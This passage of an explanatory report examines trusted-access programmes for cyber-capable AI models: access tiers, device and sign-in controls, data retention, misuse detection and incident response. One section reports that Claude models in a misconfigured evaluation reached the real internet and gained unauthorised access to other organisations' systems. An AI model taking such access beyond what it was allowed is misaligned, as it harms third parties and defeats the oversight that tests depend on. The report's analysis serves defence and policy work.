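| Did the access go further? | No sign of it beyond the vendor's environment | The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models |

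The group therefore had access to the model for at least two weeks. Anthropic's statement referred to a report of unauthorised access, which suggests the company learned of it from journalists and not from its own monitoring. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what its investigation found, so the method and the date the access ended remain uncertain.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 or so approved companies probably had access. That is a good argument for limiting the number of users, but the group reportedly got in through a supplier that helps Anthropic develop its models, so vetting the Glasswing companies more carefully would not have stopped it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but a hobbyist group's success is weak evidence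 of that.

### What the organisation decides

An employer is often better placed than an AI company to choose who gets trusted access. The employer knows who resigned last week, who is on leave, and whether a client has agreed to a test.

In return, the employer takes on duties that an AI company can't perform from outside. OpenAI's terms let an organisation give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it. The organisation is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that an unauthorised person has used them. It must also tell OpenAI in writing if the answers in its application become inaccurate.

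The employer may soon do some of the monitoring too. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that looks for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials and sends warnings directly to the customer, without Anthropic's staff reviewing them. This keeps confidential work away from outsiders. But if the employee who receives the warnings is the one misusing the model, nobody else may see them. An organisation that uses the system should send the warnings to at least two people, one of whom has no trusted access.

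### Limiting who can use the access

Without a limit, an administrator who is tired of requests may give everyone access. Anthropic's caps of 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access prevent that in a large company. Counting administrators towards the caps makes sense because they can usually add themselves to the group.

Going over the cap cuts off every workspace, so an administrator who adds one colleague too many during an emergency could stop the whole team's work. It's sensible to leave a few seats empty.

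Assigning access by role or workspace prevents employees from getting it by default. Anthropic requires administrators on its Enterprise plan to create a custom role and choose which groups receive it, because the built-in roles don't include trusted access. OpenAI tells administrators to leave Daybreak off in the workspace's default settings and turn it on only for the intended role. Otherwise, new employees could receive reduced safeguards on their first day.

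Everyone in a group gets the roles attached to it. Suppose an administrator attaches trusted access to a group called "security-tools", and a colleague later adds 30 people to the group so that they can read a shared folder. All 30 now have trusted access, though nobody decided to give it to them. Using a separate group only for trusted access avoids this problem.

### Accounts, devices, networks and staff

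Company-domain accounts prevent a worker from keeping access through a personal email address that the employer can't close. They also make outsiders easier to spot in the user list, although a contractor with a company address will look like an employee. The organisation can label contractors' accounts and set each one to expire when the contract ends.

Single sign-on lets an administrator disable a departing employee's company account once instead of removing the person from each service. OpenAI tells organisations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red. If single sign-on were optional, a former employee might still get in with an older login. Disabling the company account may not end open sessions, so the administrator should end those too.

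Single sign-on also concentrates risk. An intruder who controls the login system may be able to add an account to the approved group, and the AI company would see a normal sign-in by an approved user. An alert to the security team whenever someone joins that group would make this harder to hide.

Organisation-controlled devices reduce the risk that someone signs in from a home computer carrying malware. The employer can install updates on its own devices and erase a lost one. If the vendor system in the Mythos case had accepted only the contractor's own computers, the worker's login would probably have failed on other members' machines. The worker could still have typed in requests for the other members, but they would have been less able to use the model whenever they liked.

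Anthropic requires malware protection on managed devices only for Specialized Access. This requirement seems to start at too high a tier, since users with Red Team Access also handle dangerous code. Antivirus software may delete the samples they need to study, so some will be tempted to turn it off. A second, isolated machine lets them examine malware while leaving protection running on the laptop they use to sign in.

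Outbound network controls restrict which outside systems an organisation's computers can contact. They can stop malware from sending stolen files to an attacker and keep an AI agent from reaching systems outside an agreed test. Penetration testers need different connections for each client, so someone has to update the rules for every test and remove the permissions afterwards.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations built by a single contractor. The models were running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the contractor's misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems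 during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the connection to a misunderstanding with the contractor.

A default block on outside connections, tested before each run, would probably have contained the models. The episode also shows that reconstructing events afterwards is hard. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

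Employers use background checks to look for a record of dishonesty or a false identity. The checks can't predict what someone will do next year, and a criminal using a real person's identity can pass them, as the North Korean operative did at KnowBe4. The worker in the Mythos case might well have passed too, since the group reportedly acted out of curiosity. Other controls therefore have to limit what an employee with a clean record can do.

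Summer Fowler, in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), advises companies to keep vendors' systems separate, give vendors short-lived credentials and record which model each person used. IANS also recommends listing the suppliers that have access to Mythos or similar tools. An organisation can't ask a supplier to remove a departing worker's access if it doesn't know the supplier has access.

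### Choosing tiers for a firm of 352 people

Suppose a software company has 12 penetration testers, 40 other security staff and 300 developers. The penetration testers attack the company's own products with permission. Fifteen of the developers regularly confirm reported vulnerabilities in login and payment code, while the other 285 write ordinary features. Anthropic's guidance would lead to this division:

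| Group | People | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testers | 12 | Red Team Access | They write exploits and imitate attackers |
| Other security staff | 40 | Defense Access | They investigate alerts, malware and vulnerabilities |
| Developers who confirm vulnerabilities | 15 | Defense Access | Their work regularly meets the public safeguards |
| Other developers | 285 | None | The public models can review code and fix known flaws |

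Even a power company wouldn't qualify for Specialized Access simply because it runs critical infrastructure. It would have to show that its testers have permission to attack such systems and that Red Team Access blocks work they need to do.

If three of the other security staff are administrators, the company uses 15 of its 75 Red Team seats. The rule that only members of the named testing team may join keeps the 40 analysts out of the higher tier. The cap alone would not, because all 52 security staff would fit under it.

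The division reduces risk considerably. If each account has the invented 0.5% yearly risk used earlier, and the risks are independent, an intruder has about a 7% chance each year of getting into at least one of the 15 Red Team seats. If all 352 people could use the same capabilities, that chance would be about 83%, and many more employees would be able to misuse the access themselves.

But if the division is too strict, a developer who needs an exploit once a year may ask to borrow a tester's login, and the company's records will then show the wrong person. The company could instead let developers send their requests to the testing team, which runs them and records who asked. This is slower, so it works only if the testers usually respond within a day or so.

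If 15% of the company's 67 trusted users leave each year, about 10 accounts will need closing. If those accounts stay open for 14 days on average, former employees will have a combined 140 days of access a year. Closing each account within one day would cut that to at most 10 days. The company should also remove access when someone changes jobs within the company, which is easier to forget because the person still works there.

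Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Claude Console account, which developers use for programs, as separate organisations, so approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. A company that uses both must apply twice and check both lists whenever someone leaves.

OpenAI's tiers would divide the staff in a similar way, with the 12 testers on Daybreak Red and the other 55 people on Blue. However, GPT-6 Astra also refuses less for Blue users if their workspace is approved for Red, so getting Red for the testers would loosen that model for everyone else too. GPT-6.2 Astra reduces refusals only for users who have Red themselves. Putting the testers in a separate workspace would probably avoid the problem on GPT-6 Astra, if OpenAI approves only that workspace for Red.

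### When the provider accepts the organisation's word

Anthropic relies on self-attestation for most of these controls, and OpenAI accepts it for phishing-resistant sign-in. Self-attestation spares an AI company from inspecting thousands of customers, which would be expensive and would delay approvals. Many banks and government agencies would also refuse to let an AI company examine their internal systems. Inspections would also give the AI company detailed records of every customer's defences, which would be useful to anyone who broke into its systems.

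A formal statement has some value because someone at the organisation has to read the requirements, and the organisation can lose its access and face legal claims if an answer is false. But these consequences mainly deter deliberate lies. An administrator may believe that everyone uses a security key, not knowing that a colleague exempted one team two years ago.

An accurate statement can also become outdated. If the SEC had stated in June 2023 that its X account used multi-factor authentication, the statement would have been true then but wrong for the six months before the attack.

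The AI company could check some controls much more easily than others.

| Control | Where Anthropic asks for it | How a provider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Red Team and Specialized; Defense from 15 December 2026 | Read the sign-in method reported by the organisation's login system |
| Company-domain accounts | Red Team and Specialized | Look at the users' email addresses |
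| Organisation-controlled devices | Red Team and Specialized | Require a certificate installed on each approved device |
| Outbound network controls | Red Team and Specialized | Review the rules and attempt a connection that should fail |
| Background checks | Red Team and Specialized | See dated proof of completion, without the private details |
| Single sign-on | Specialized | Try to sign in another way |
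| Malware protection | Specialized | See a report from the software that manages the devices |

The first check in the table works because, with single sign-on, the organisation's login system sends the AI company a signed message confirming who the user is. Common standards allow the message to include how the user signed in, for example with a hardware key. The AI company could refuse trusted access if the message shows a weaker method. A dishonest organisation could still make its login system report the wrong method, and a badly configured system could do so by accident, but the check would catch many honest mistakes.

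For controls that need a person to inspect them, an auditor can test a random sample. If a fraction f of accounts lacks a control and the auditor checks m of them, then in a large organisation:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^m

If 5% of accounts have a weak sign-in method, an auditor who checks 20 accounts has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and an auditor who checks 59 has a 95% chance. Red Team Access has at most 75 users per organisation, so the auditor could check them all. The case for relying on an organisation's own assurance is therefore weaker at the higher tiers, because the potential harm is greater and there are fewer users to check.

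OpenAI's separate route for organisations has a practical basis. An employee who uses single sign-on authenticates with the employer, so OpenAI doesn't see the security key and can't check which model of key it is during registration, as it does for individuals. OpenAI could require a second, personal login, but employees would then have an account that might still work after they leave. Letting the employer manage sign-in also protects the employee's other work accounts, which may hold the same client files.

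These reasons justify a different method of checking, but not less checking. Yubico argued that organisations can no longer rely on software-based controls, yet the OpenAI rule it was praising required hardware keys only for individuals. Yubico sells these keys and would benefit from a wider rule, but a company's Red users still seem to need at least as much checking as a freelancer with Blue access.

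OpenAI has begun to close this gap for its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which an approved organisation can use only after OpenAI verifies that it has the required security setup. Extending this check to all of Daybreak Red would take more staff time, but OpenAI could start with the sign-in method, which software can check automatically.

### Work for clients

Many security professionals work for outside clients, who aren't vetted just because the professionals are. A criminal could hire an honest testing firm, claim to own a competitor's website and receive a list of ways to break into it. The firm can reduce this risk by checking the client's registration and asking the client to place a particular file on the website to show that they control it. An intruder who had already broken in could also place the file, so calling the website owner's published phone number is a useful second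 check.

Anthropic's basic approval covers only work on an organisation's own code and systems, along with independent bug bounty research. To serve customers, an approved organisation needs separate permission for each service or product. Anthropic divides these by how much control the customer has:

| Arrangement | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed | Applications open |
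| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Applications open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | For example, send the model their own requests | Not available |

A managed service puts an employee between the customer and the model. The employee can notice that a customer wants exploits for systems outside the contract, or remove working attack code that the customer doesn't need. Anthropic also requires the organisation to confirm six security commitments and name a company officer who approves the service, which gives that officer a reason to ask how the service works before customers start using it.

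A constrained product has no employee reviewing each answer, so its design has to do more to prevent misuse. A scanner that returns only a list of flaws won't write ransomware, but an attacker might upload someone else's code and use the list to find a way into their systems. The supplier could ask customers to prove that they control the code, although this is difficult for open-source software, which anyone may legitimately download and examine.

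The software company in the example might also hire outside testers. It can't give them access by adding them to its own workspace, because Anthropic tells the testing firm to submit its own application. This keeps one company's approval from extending to its suppliers, but a testing firm may need two approvals before its first job, one for Red Team Access and one for a managed service. Anthropic aims to review managed service applications in about a week, but its Red Team reviews are running late.

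OpenAI also limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal work and excludes security services sold to others. Its partner programme, described in *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, instead covers products and services that partners operate for customers. According to the trade publication Pipeline, approved partners can use Blue or Red in their products, managed services and client engagements. The partners include Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

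Large partners can bring advanced tools to hospitals and small businesses that have no security staff. They also become attractive targets because one partner may hold source code and vulnerability reports from hundreds of clients. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* advises service providers to define which customers and systems they will cover before they add Daybreak. Separate workspaces for each client would also stop an employee on one job from reading another client's files.

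Government contractors face a similar restriction. OpenAI's terms for its government programme let contractors and defence companies use their access only to support approved government work. They can't use it for their own corporate security or to develop commercial products. An employee who does both approved government work and other work would need two separate setups, and the contractor would have to make sure the employee uses the right one.

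### Access through other platforms

An organisation can also use trusted access inside another company's product. Cursor, an AI coding tool, lets business customers apply to Anthropic's programme from its settings. Cursor says in *Cyber Safeguards* that any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic, and that Cursor takes on none of Anthropic's obligations. The page covers the Opus models that were in the programme before October 2026.

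Cursor requires the customer to create a dedicated group and turns on the less restricted models only for that group's members. Anthropic's workspaces follow the same principle, but the administrator has to maintain the Cursor group as well. If the software company removes a tester from Claude but not from the Cursor group, the tester may still be able to use the less restricted models in Cursor. Single sign-on helps if it covers both products.

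The platform is also another place where access can leak, because it passes the customer's requests to Anthropic. An intruder at the platform might be able to read confidential code or send requests in an approved customer's name. The customer's security keys wouldn't prevent this, because the intruder would already be inside the platform. Anthropic offers Defense Access and Red Team Access through such platforms but not Specialized Access, so fewer companies' systems handle the most dangerous capabilities.

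An organisation that needs Red Team Access for a few testers could have them use Anthropic's own service and keep Cursor for everyone else's ordinary coding. The testers would lose some convenience, but the organisation would trust one fewer supplier with its unpatched vulnerabilities.

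## Detecting misuse from a correctly signed-in account and withdrawing access

An intruder who copies a session token from an approved tester's laptop gets into an account that the AI company has already vetted. The tester may also use his own access for crime. Neither has to get past an identity check or a security key, so the company can stop them only by noticing what the account does. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company doesn't expect vetting to prevent all misuse, and it requires applicants to answer further questions after they get access.

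### What an account's behaviour can reveal

A provider can compare an account's activity with its own past and with the work its owner described.

| Signal | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation in security work |
|---|---|---|
| New place or device | Someone else holds a copy of the session | The owner is travelling, uses a VPN or keeps a separate machine for malware |
| Jump in volume | A thief is using up the allowance or reselling it | A break-in has produced thousands of log entries to read overnight |
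| Change of subject | A different person is asking | The owner has a new client |
| Targets outside the stated work | The account is attacking systems without permission | A bug bounty programme has added new systems |
| Repeated blocked requests | The user is trying to get past the safeguards | The safeguards keep blocking legitimate work |
| Link to a known criminal group | The group is using the account | The owner is investigating the group |

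A malware analyst may produce several of these signals in an ordinary week, though most of them would justify a closer look on an accountant's account. Checking the sign-in location and device also helps only against outsiders, because an account owner who turns to crime signs in from their usual laptop.

The provider can compare an account's requests with the owner's application. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to one customer, limits the reduced safeguards to the uses the customer described. But a description such as "testing our clients' websites" covers almost any website. A list of systems would be more useful, though a testing firm would have to name its clients and update the list with every contract.

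An employer can make this comparison without telling the AI company who its clients are. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) describes an interface that gives an organisation's security team access to employees' conversations and activity records. The team could check whether the targets in a tester's conversations match the employer's current contracts, but a freelancer has no security team to do this.

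Outside information can also expose a misused account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the company compares possible misuse with trusted intelligence sources to find compromised accounts. OpenAI (2025) also described banning accounts potentially linked to North Korean hackers after an industry partner alerted it.

Providers can act on a single request or on the whole account. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its classifiers sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned that legitimate work might trigger this, and said the company planned to replace most account-level checks with request-level ones. Request-level checks disrupt honest users less, because they lose one answer rather than access to a model. But each request from a stolen account may look unremarkable, so providers still need a way to review the whole account.

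### Why most alarms are false

Compromised accounts are rare, so even a good detector will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a programme has 20,000 trusted users, intruders control 10 of their accounts, and a detector catches 90% of the compromised accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9 compromised accounts and about 200 honest users. These numbers are invented, since neither company's programme guidance says how accurate its detector is.

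| | Compromised | Not compromised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 19,790 | 19,791 |
| Total | 10 | 19,990 | 20,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 alarms are real, or about 4%. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of accounts that are compromised (0.05% in this example), s is the share of compromised accounts that the detector catches, and f is the share of uncompromised accounts that it wrongly flags.

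Catching more intruders would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught all 10, that share would be less than 5%. Reducing false alarms matters far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest accounts instead of 1%, about 31% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 2,200, which would be very difficult with signals as noisy as those in the first table.

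The result also depends on how often the detector runs. If it checks each user weekly with a 1% false alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent, an honest user has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99^52). In practice the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as penetration testers who change clients often.

Suspending every flagged account would stop 9 intruders but lock out about 200 honest defenders. Some of those defenders would be responding to an incident, when their activity is most likely to look unusual and losing access does the most harm.

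Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they are expensive and make mistakes. At half an hour each, 209 alarms take about 105 hours to review. If that many arrive every week, the provider needs about three full-time reviewers who understand security work. If the reviewers confirmed 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, they would confirm about 8 compromised accounts and 10 honest ones. More than half of the confirmed accounts would belong to honest users, so a reviewer's suspicion alone is weak grounds for a permanent ban.

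Asking the user to authenticate again disrupts an honest user much less than withdrawing access, because the user only has to touch a hardware key. It also stops a thief who is using a copied session on another computer, since the thief doesn't have the key. If the thief got in with a copied synced passkey, the provider has to require the hardware key, because the thief could use the same passkey to authenticate again.

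Suppose 6 of the 9 real alarms involve stolen sessions and 3 involve owners misusing their own accounts. The 6 thieves fail the check, and so do 10 honest users who have left their keys at home. Real cases then make up 6 of the 16 failures, or about 38%, compared with 4% of alarms before the check. The provider could pause the reduced safeguards on those 16 accounts and leave the other 193 alone for the moment.

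But the 3 criminal owners are among the 193 who passed. Requiring a touch of the security key is a good response to an alarm about a new place or device, because the touch shows that the owner is probably still there. It doesn't explain why someone is using the account to request exploits against a hospital. To find that out, the provider needs to ask who authorised the test, and perhaps check the answer with the hospital.

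When a program runs at night, nobody is there to touch a security key, so an alarm about an API key has to go to the organisation's administrator. If the administrator doesn't recognise the activity, deleting the API key does little harm compared with leaving it active.

### Keeping prompts long enough to investigate

Many forms of misuse can be detected only by comparing requests made at different times. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that look like ordinary research individually but together may amount to an attempted attack. A provider can't make these comparisons if it deletes each request as soon as it answers.

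Until 2026, many business customers had zero data retention (ZDR), meaning Anthropic did not keep their prompts and answers. On 9 June Anthropic ended ZDR by default for its most capable models, sold as Mythos and Fable, and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Trusted users must accept retention on every model in the Cyber Verification Program, unless they have an exemption.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike its data retention rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic calls retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but admits that it could seriously hurt the business if competitors don't follow. Companies rarely take such a risk voluntarily, which makes the security argument more believable.

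Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Keeping records for 30 days would have covered all of the hypothetical break-in at Mara's account, which lasted from day 15 to day 25. If a theft went unnoticed for 60 days, the provider would have lost the first half of the record, including how the theft began. Keeping everything for a year would fix this, but the provider would then hold about twelve times as much confidential material that could be stolen.

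### The conflict with client confidentiality

A penetration tester often promises to keep a client's unpatched flaws secret. If she pastes one into a model whose provider retains data, the provider keeps a copy, which the client may never have agreed to. The same applies to logs from a break-in, which may contain customers' names or working passwords.

Large organisations have further obligations. Businesses told Anthropic that they must tell their customers about each new company that holds those customers' data, and update contracts to match. Many must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules usually don't allow access by a reviewer at an AI company.

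These objections also concern security. A store of trusted users' conversations would be one of the best collections of unfixed vulnerabilities, and an intruder in the provider's systems could search it. But without that store, an intruder in a client's account may go unnoticed for longer and read the same vulnerabilities there.

Individuals have little choice about whether providers keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic's consumer plans already kept them before the June rule, and OpenAI has never offered ZDR on its consumer plans. Mara can ask her clients for permission, remove names before she uploads a file, or use an open-weight model on her own machine for the most sensitive code.

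### Anthropic's exemptions and customer-held storage

Some organisations can still use Anthropic's strongest models without data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for eligible customers' internal use of the Fable models. An organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use zero data retention (ZDR) with every model in the Cyber Verification Program, for internal work only.

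The real-time classifiers still check an exempt organisation's requests, and Anthropic may withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. But Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, which checks on single requests miss. An exempt organisation with Red Team Access therefore has both reduced safeguards and weaker monitoring. Anthropic could partly make up for the weaker monitoring by requiring exempt organisations to keep their own logs and search them for signs of theft.

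A single rule is hard to apply across several companies' systems, as Amazon Bedrock shows. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when customers use Claude through Bedrock, the retained data stays with Amazon, which is also the data processor. Because Bedrock can't yet pass flagged cases to human reviewers, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that are exempt from retention. An organisation willing to let Anthropic inspect its flagged requests therefore can't join through Bedrock unless it has an exemption.

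Google's Agent Platform avoids this problem by having customers turn on data sharing with Anthropic. They must do so for each model and location they use, so an organisation that adds a region must remember to turn on sharing there too.

Anthropic's planned solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September 2026 after working with more than 100 customers. The customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of recent activity and send any warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

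The system is well suited to stolen credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief and knows its own employees' habits. It is weaker if the customer itself is misusing its access, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would learn in that case.

Anthropic is introducing the system in phases. Its technical documentation already lists the system as an available arrangement, but the Cyber Verification Program's help page still describes general availability as upcoming. Once the system is generally available, Bedrock customers that join it will be able to apply for trusted access.

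### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have ZDR. In August 2026 the company said it would go on offering ZDR with its most advanced models. To detect misuse spread over several requests, it introduced Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes. With ZDR, it works as follows:

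1. The customer keeps its prompts and answers in storage it controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, but not the content.
4. The customer receives the full alert and investigates using its own records.
5. OpenAI decides from the limited signal whether to act against the account.
6. The customer can appeal, and may choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

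Letting the customer choose what to disclose at the last step protects confidentiality but makes appeals difficult to judge. An honest testing firm can clear itself by showing a contract and the requests that caused the alert, but a dishonest firm can show only its harmless requests. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems of such systems, but argues that encryption and related methods can still give customers stronger guarantees than a written policy.

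OpenAI's data rules allow it to exclude a customer from ZDR on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand. Advance notice is fair to an honest organisation, but it should go to someone other than the employee whose activity caused the concern.

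| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, normally for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, except on Bedrock |
| Anthropic's ZDR exemption | Nowhere after the answer | Nobody |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | In the customer's cloud account | The customer |
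| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| OpenAI's retention for severe-risk investigations | With OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI reviewers |

Joining Daybreak doesn't change an organisation's retention settings. OpenAI requires a project with ZDR to set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber, but its help page mentions no such condition for the other Daybreak models. A Red organisation might therefore use GPT-6 Astra with reduced refusals while OpenAI checks its requests only one at a time. Requiring Private Safety Processing for everything under Red would add little work for organisations that already have to set it up for GPT-6 Cyber.

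### Responding to a suspected compromise

Once a provider has good reason to think that someone is misusing an account, it has to contain the damage before it has all the facts. The table lists the main steps and what OpenAI's and Anthropic's public guidance covers.

| Step | What the companies document | What they leave unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend trusted access | Both can reduce or withdraw it | How much evidence they need, and how quickly they act |
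| End sessions | OpenAI users can review their own sessions | Whether suspension also signs everyone out |
| Revoke keys | Administrators can remove them | Whether the provider does so itself after an alarm |
| Tell the user | OpenAI sends a notice when it revokes access | How it reaches an owner whose email an intruder controls |
| Review past activity | Rules on retention and on who may read flagged content | Whether it warns the user's clients or the intruder's targets |
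| Restore or remove access | OpenAI lets some users reapply, without promising approval | What a user must show after a theft, or after an accusation of misuse |

OpenAI's April 2026 plan lists several responses short of removal: blocking more requests, lowering an account's quota, asking the user to authenticate again, or moving the account to a lower tier. These responses suit uncertain alarms because an honest user who temporarily loses the reduced safeguards can still do ordinary work. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

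The first three steps work best together, because an intruder who loses only the reduced safeguards can still read the owner's files. The provider or administrator should also look for passkeys, API keys, service accounts and AI agents that the intruder may have created.

An administrator who is the first to discover the theft shouldn't rely on the Daybreak setting alone. OpenAI says changes to a project's access can take up to 15 minutes to apply, and an automated attack can make many requests in that time. Also deleting the key and ending the user's sessions gives the intruder fewer ways to continue.

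The warning to the owner should go through a channel that the intruder is unlikely to control, such as a phone number the owner registered earlier. In an organisation, a warning about a possible insider should go to a named security contact. The message should give more detail than "We have restricted your account". The date and approximate location of the suspicious activity would help Mara work out which device to wipe.

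Investigators should preserve the record of past activity at once, because it starts to disappear after 30 days. They should then review it to establish what the intruder read and what he asked the model to make. Mara's client needs to know what he read so that it can fix its two flaws quickly. The companies he planned to attack need to know what he asked for, and the provider may be the only one who knows which companies they are.

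Before restoring Mara's access, the provider could ask her to confirm that she has wiped the laptop, to remove any credentials she doesn't recognise and to repeat her identity check. OpenAI's help page doesn't set out a process for victims of theft. For policy decisions, OpenAI tells users to follow the instructions in their notice.

An owner who deliberately misused the access shouldn't get it back, and may try another company. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report notes that attackers may use several companies' models in one operation. OpenAI has called for AI companies to share abuse patterns and technical indicators faster, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, or a similar group. Sharing the names of removed users would go further, and could do serious harm if done too early. When 4% of alarms are real, most people on a shared list of suspects would be honest, and they could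 lose access everywhere.

### Whether anyone has lost trusted access for misuse

There appears to be no published case or count of OpenAI or Anthropic withdrawing trusted access for misuse. The documented removals have other causes. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports losing access on 7 July 2026 only because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. Others lost access after OpenAI's verification error in August, and the company also removes people whose security keys no longer meet its rules.

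OpenAI publishes cases of misuse by other customers. Its report on the North Korean accounts appeared a year before the trusted access programme began. Its February 2026 report describes a banned account linked to Chinese law enforcement, but that user was planning covert influence operations, not attacks on computers.

The lack of cases is hard to interpret. Misuse by trusted users may be very rare, the companies may have missed it, or they may have dealt with it privately to protect the customer. The programmes are also less than a year old.

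The companies could publish a few summary figures without naming customers or revealing which signals they use. These could include the number of suspensions and the share later reversed, which would give some idea of how many honest users they suspend. The typical time between the first misuse and the suspension would be especially useful because it measures how long an intruder keeps access, one of the main terms in the earlier formula for expected harm.
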